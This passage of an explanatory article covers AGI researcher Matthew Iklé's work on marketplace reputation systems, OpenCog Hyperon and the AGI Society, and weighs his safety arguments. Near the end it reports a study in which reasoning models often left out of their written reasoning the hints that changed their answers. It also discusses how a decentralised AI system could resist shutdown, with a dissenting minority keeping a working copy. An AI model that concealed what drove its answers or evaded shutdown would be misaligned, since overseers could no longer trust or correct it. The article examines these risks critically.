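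The theory behind Phi is disputed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that it implies a simple error-correcting circuit, if large enough, would be far more conscious than a human being. He published Tononi's 14-page rebuttal in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Iklé and colleagues were more cautious about Phi than their paper's title suggests. They treated it as one interesting measure of how a system integrates information, and some of them thought it captured only one aspect of consciousness.

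### SingularityNET and TrueAGI

Iklé probably moved from Adams State to SingularityNET during 2018. *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, June 2018) lists him at the SingularityNET Foundation, though he was still a professor in Colorado at the time. The Phi paper, from late 2018, lists both employers but refers to his professorship in the past tense.

It is unclear when he became Chief Science Officer there and at TrueAGI, another of Goertzel's ventures, because the University of Wisconsin–Madison alumni page that gives both titles is undated. TrueAGI existed by October 2023, when Goertzel listed it among his affiliations. On the alumni page, Iklé describes his work as foundational AGI research. He says he had recently needed to learn two subjects for it: homotopy type theory, a modern approach to the foundations of mathematics, and fully homomorphic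 encryption, a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

The page also mentions "two patents pending", without titles, numbers or co-inventors. It is unclear what inventions they cover or whether the applications succeeded.

### Reputation and cheating

A marketplace where anyone can sell AI services, often anonymously, needs a way to tell good sellers from frauds. Iklé co-wrote several papers on this with Anton Kolonin, a researcher in Novosibirsk who was first author of them all. Their system, "weighted liquid rank", gives more weight to ratings from reputable people and to ratings of larger purchases. In its simplest form, a seller's score for a given period is

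score = Σ(F·G·R) / Σ(G·R)

where F is a buyer's rating, G is what the buyer paid and R is the buyer's own reputation. Suppose one honest buyer with a reputation of 0.8 pays $100 and gives a rating of 0.2. Five accomplices with reputations of 0.1 pay $10 each and give the top rating of 1. The plain average is 0.87. With weights of 80 for the honest buyer and 1 for each accomplice, the score is only 0.25. The system then blends this with the seller's earlier reputation.

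The 2018 paper also proposes using such scores to govern blockchains. In Bitcoin, a participant's influence depends on computing power, and in many other systems it depends on money held. The proposal bases influence on reputation instead, partly to stop the rich from taking over. But weighting ratings by payment still gives money influence, since the ratings of a buyer who spends ten times as much count ten times as much. A logarithmic scale would reduce this advantage, but it made results worse in the authors' later simulations.

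The main test was a simulated market with 1,000 participants trading for six months (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*). A tenth of them were sellers. In the basic set-up, a fifth of the participants were scammers, who formed rings to praise each other and traded ten times as often as honest participants. In a "healthy" market an honest purchase was on average 100 times as large as a scammer's, in a "semi-healthy" one 20 times and in an "unhealthy" one 10 times. The table gives the share of honest buyers' money that went to scammers:

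| Market | No system | Recommended settings | Range over nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.03% to 0.06% |
| Semi-healthy | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% to 0.14% |
| Unhealthy | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.07% to 1.32% |

The system helped only when fake purchases were tiny compared with real ones. In the unhealthy market, every setting increased losses, in one case by a factor of 22, presumably because fake praise counted for more and buyers trusted the scores. Even without the system, scammers took only 6 cents of every $100, so the stakes were low. Because buyers and sellers were separate groups, buyers had no reputations of their own, so the experiment tested only the weighting by payment.

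In *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity*, Kolonin, Duong and colleagues (2022) let 90% of participants both buy and sell, so the raters' own reputations became a factor. They compared two ways for buyers to use reputation scores. If two sellers score 0.8 and 0.2, buyers can all go to the first ("winner take all") or split 80 to 20 ("roulette wheel"). Splitting raised average satisfaction from 0.76 to 0.89 and lowered inequality from 0.43 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 means that everyone trades in proportion to the quality of what they offer.

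The authors conclude that fairness also leads to better products. But in the healthy market in their 2019 simulations, winner-take-all raised satisfaction by 11% and splitting by only 1%. Which method is better for buyers seems to depend on the market.

### Liquid democracy

In a liquid democracy, people can usually vote themselves or give their vote to someone they trust. In *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies*, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2022) use the term for communities of people and AI systems in which reputation gives members power. They set out four principles: ratings are weighted by the rater's reputation, recent ratings count more, all ratings are public, and human ratings always take precedence over those from AI systems. The last principle is meant to stop a hostile AI, or the people who control one, from taking over, but the paper doesn't test it.

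What it does test is a harder kind of cheating. Scammers now made purchases as large and as frequent as everyone else's, and periodically dropped their accounts and came back under new names. In response, the authors tried giving more weight to buyers who had been in the market longer or had spent more there. These are the shares of honest buyers' money lost to scams, by how often scammers changed accounts:

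| Weighting | 10 days | 30 days | 92 days | 182 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation system | 4.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Similar to Google's PageRank | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Payment | 3.0% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Payment and time in market | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Payment and total spending | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Losses fall most, by 96%, when scammers change accounts every 10 days and so never build up a history. Real scammers would adapt, and if they chose the most profitable of the four periods, time weighting would cut losses from 4.4% to 1.7%, or by about 60%. That is still the strongest result in this series of papers. Time weighting probably disadvantages honest newcomers, whose ratings count for less.

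Both 2022 papers cite nothing later than 2019, so the work may be a few years older than its publication date.

### Embeddings

Meanwhile, Iklé and several SingularityNET colleagues returned to the problem of choosing inferences. An embedding represents an item as a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists. In word embeddings, "man" minus "woman" often roughly equals "king" minus "queen". Goertzel, Duncan and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding Vector Differences Can Be Aligned With Uncertain Intensional Logic Differences*, looked for the same pattern in an OpenCog store of biological knowledge. Their program, DeepWalk, followed paths through the store and treated each path like a sentence, so that atoms with similar neighbours got similar embeddings.

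The pattern appeared, with "B cell differentiation" minus "T cell differentiation" roughly equal to "B cell proliferation" minus "T cell proliferation". PLN can also compare concepts logically, by the properties that one has and the other lacks, and by this measure the two differences were also very similar. The authors suggest that a program could therefore look for useful steps in an argument near the line between the embeddings of its premises and its conclusion.

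They give only this one worked comparison and call the results preliminary. The store was meant to help explain longevity, but their sample inference on that subject is weak. PLN places the gene ITPR3 among those that become more active with age, with a strength of only 0.12 and a confidence of 0.06.

### Hyperon

Most of these pieces now belong to Hyperon, a redesign of OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the new system as mostly written from scratch. The theory of mind behind it is largely the same. The main changes are a knowledge store that can spread over many machines and a new programming language, MeTTa, in which developers write the reasoning methods that work on the store. The paper lists Iklé among the "major co-creators", along with Alexey Potapov and Andre Senna, but its opening account of the project doesn't specify which parts were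 his.

The Hyperon project's undated forum lists the components separately. One connects MeTTa to large databases, and another, called MORK, keeps data in working memory for speed. The list also includes ECAN, PLN, and a version of NARS, the reasoning system of PLN's critic Pei Wang. Another component lets MeTTa programs call large language models. The forum describes the reference version of MeTTa as a place to experiment and build prototypes.

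Measured results are scarce. The forum reports that a tool that translates part of MeTTa into another language makes programs run "hundreds of times faster", but doesn't identify the programs or machines used to get that figure. Goertzel (2025) still presented Hyperon as "a practical path" to AGI at that year's AGI conference. As of late 2026, no test of the complete system against other AI systems is known, and it isn't known whether ECAN can direct attention in a store of millions of atoms as it did in the smokes problem.

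## Conference leadership and public views on AGI, 2011 to 2026

Iklé chaired the 2025 conference where Goertzel presented Hyperon. The annual series began in 2008 and is now run by the AGI Society, a non-profit registered in Delaware. According to the society's *Governance* page, it formed its first board in September 2011, with Iklé as treasurer. Its *Leadership & Board* page still lists him as treasurer. All six directors now listed were on the original board of eight. One of them, Pei Wang, the critic of PLN, has been vice chair on both boards.

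Iklé has also regularly edited the conference proceedings. dblp lists him as co-editor for 2012, 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2025, and as first-named editor for 2026. The conference grew a great deal in that time. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), from the Shenzhen meeting, contains 16 full papers and 5 poster papers from 30 submissions. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), edited by Iklé, Franz and colleagues, contains 60 full papers from 167 submissions. But AI research as a whole also grew quickly in those years, so the figures are poor evidence that the society's own approaches gained support.

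As chair of AGI-25, which met at Reykjavík University in August 2025, Iklé said he didn't expect AGI to come from "small tweaks" and that the organisers were looking for "paradigm shifts" (IceNews' *World's leading Artificial General Intelligence conference to be held in Reykjavík*). The main guest speaker, Turing Award winner Richard Sutton, held a similar view. He called for systems that keep learning as they go and said the AI industry had in many ways strayed from its original mission.

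Iklé also chaired AGI-26, held in San Francisco from 27 to 30 July 2026. In its press release, he called AGI "the most important scientific and engineering quest of our era" and said the conference existed to keep that quest rigorous, imaginative and responsible (MyToken's *AGI Society Announces 19th Annual Summit on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The release lists the SingularityNET team as its contact, so his work for the conference overlaps with his job there.

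Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, MIT and Tufts University among the speakers' institutions. The AGI Society's *Events* page names two of the speakers as the psychologist Alison Gopnik and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of large neural networks. No account of their talks has been found. The best record of the meeting is the proceedings. Their publisher, Springer, describes the papers as a search for "a fundamental structure of AGI" and reports a much wider variety of approaches.

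### Timelines

Iklé's fullest public statement of his views is an interview with Unite.AI, a news site about AI, probably from about 2024. The interviewer asked about Goertzel's forecast of AGI by 2029. Iklé gave no date or probability of his own, and recalled that he had been more optimistic in the early to mid 2010s. In those years, he and his colleagues were first testing whether ECAN could guide PLN.

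His statements as conference chair don't include a date either. He may have changed his mind since the interview, given how far AI has advanced, but no later forecast by him is known. He also has no known estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction and no known position on a particular law.

### The case for combining networks with logic

In the interview, Iklé was doubtful about large neural networks as a route to AGI and favoured a neuro-symbolic design, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules of logic. A neural network learns by adjusting a very large number of weights until its outputs fit its training data. This works well for images and language, where nobody can write down adequate rules. But what it learns is spread across the weights, so an engineer can't easily find one belief and correct it. In a logical system, each belief is a separate statement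 that people can read and change, but messy information about the world has to be converted into statements first.

In a hybrid, the network could do that part. Suppose a network classifies the animal in a photograph from the zoo in the earlier example as a bird, with 80% confidence. PLN can use that estimate as a premise and infer, as before, a probability of 0.75 that the animal can fly. If the keepers then clip the birds' wings, someone can update the statement about birds without retraining the network.

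The advantage is smaller than it was when Iklé began this work, because language models can also use new facts supplied in the prompt. Logic also can't correct a false premise. If the network assigns a 99% probability to a plastic flamingo being a bird, PLN will reason correctly from that premise and reach the wrong conclusion.

### What neural networks did in 2026

In October 2026, after the interview, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced some very strong results by its models in mathematics, computer science and physics, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture holds that a wave can focus very sharply only briefly, so its focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at its peak.

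Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions in 2019. According to Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, using an auxiliary differential equation that it constructed. The proof also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

In a second result, OpenAI's system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which most computer scientists believed and hundreds of papers took as a starting point. The hypothesis says, roughly, that the worst-case time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables.

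These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that large neural networks only recombine what people already know. A system that repeated the consensus in its training data would be unlikely to disprove the hypothesis. The results also weaken the argument that such networks can't reason reliably over many steps, since one wrong step invalidates a proof.

OpenAI put both proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step by explicit rules. This gives mathematicians much better grounds for trusting the result. It also combines a neural network with a symbolic system, so a supporter of neuro-symbolic AI could argue that logic played a part. But for local smoothing, the model produced its proof on 18 October and the Lean version followed a day later, so Lean seems to have confirmed the discovery afterwards. Lean also works only with certainties, so its success isn't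 evidence for PLN or the wider Hyperon design.

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Both were talking about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society, on whose board Iklé sits, responded with a report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which doesn't list him as an author. Neither man had given a definition of AGI or a test for it, and the society points out that researchers have no generally accepted test.

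The report compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The scores vary widely:

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

A system can evidently be nearly perfect at research-level mathematics and still fail more than half the tasks on another test. The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an unreleased model stronger than Astra, so it isn't evidence of what Astra can do.

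One result in the report bears on Iklé's remark about small tweaks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the system has to work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, but 99.9% when the testers let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. What surrounds a network can therefore matter a great deal, as supporters of hybrid designs have long argued, although this change was simple and required no new theory of mind. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

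Together, the 2026 results are strong evidence against any claim that neural networks can't do original, rigorous work. They don't settle Iklé's broader bet that a hybrid would be a better route to general intelligence, because there is no known comparison of neural networks with the complete Hyperon system.

### Understanding a system at several scales

Iklé also argues for a hybrid on safety grounds. He comes to AI from dynamical systems and thinks of minds as complex systems, in which the behaviour of the whole depends on how its many parts interact. He argues that such a system will be easier to align with human values if people understand it at several scales.

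A traffic jam, for example, can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Someone might never predict the jam from studying only individual cars, or know why it started from watching only from a helicopter. In OpenCog, the small scale would be a single link between two atoms, a larger one the attentional focus, and the largest the goals the whole system pursues. If harmless parts combined to produce harmful behaviour, an engineer who could see all these levels would have a better chance of finding the cause.

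This is a sensible argument for studying AI systems in detail, but understanding doesn't always bring control. Meteorologists understand storms at scales from droplets to continents, but they still can't steer a hurricane. Understanding also doesn't settle which values a system should have, so an engineer who knows exactly how to change its goals could still give it bad ones.

The argument is also weaker support for hybrids than it may seem. Researchers already study ordinary neural networks at several scales, from single units to the behaviour of a whole model. Hyperon programs can call large language models, so understanding a complete Hyperon system would require understanding those models too.

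### Would a public record help?

Iklé's other proposals concern who controls AGI and emphasise transparency, decentralisation and consensus. Transparency is meant to let outsiders check how a system reaches its decisions, decentralisation to stop a single company or government from controlling it, and consensus to make important changes depend on agreement among many participants. He concedes that decentralisation won't solve every problem and that transparency may not be enough.

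The second concession matters because a record of a decision is different from an explanation of it. A public ledger could show which model someone used, what they asked it and what it answered. If the weights were also public, anyone with enough computing power could run the model again and confirm the answer, but they still wouldn't know why the model gave it. A network with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces. A full record of an answer 1,000 such pieces long would contain 140 trillion operations and take more than four million years to read at one operation per second.

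The model's own account of its reasoning would be much shorter, but it may leave out what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but a public archive of such reasoning from these two would have misled its readers.

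PLN has an advantage here because its record would be a list of premises and rules, such as "gulls are birds" and "birds fly", and a person could challenge any line. But complete and correct steps don't guarantee understanding. The Lean proof of local smoothing is public, and a computer has checked every step. OpenAI nevertheless describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and asked outside experts to organise groups that would turn them into scientific understanding.

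### Can anyone stop a decentralised system?

A company that runs an AI system on its own computers can switch it off, but stopping a system run by thousands of independent participants is much harder. For example, the DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on the Ethereum blockchain, had no manager who could halt it when it was attacked in June 2016. The attacker used a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million.

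The participants did undo the theft. The fund's rules made the attacker wait about four weeks before withdrawing the money, and in that time Ethereum's developers prepared a new version of the network's software that would return it. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, announced that the change was complete on 20 July in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). But some participants rejected the change on principle and continued running the original version as a separate network, Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the stolen money.

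So consensus can stop a decentralised system, but in this case it took almost five weeks and didn't bind the people who disagreed. That was tolerable for a currency because most users moved to the new version and the old one lost much of its importance. A dangerous AI system might do harm within hours, and a minority that refused to shut it down could keep a working copy.

Consensus also depends on who gets a say, and one person can open many accounts, a problem familiar from Iklé and Kolonin's work on reputation. Their rule that human ratings come first would help only if the network could tell people from AI systems, which is difficult when accounts are anonymous.

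Designers could let a small group pause the system quickly in an emergency, but this would give that group some of the central control that Iklé wants to avoid. As far as is known, he has not said publicly how he would weigh that drawback against the benefit of a quick shutdown.
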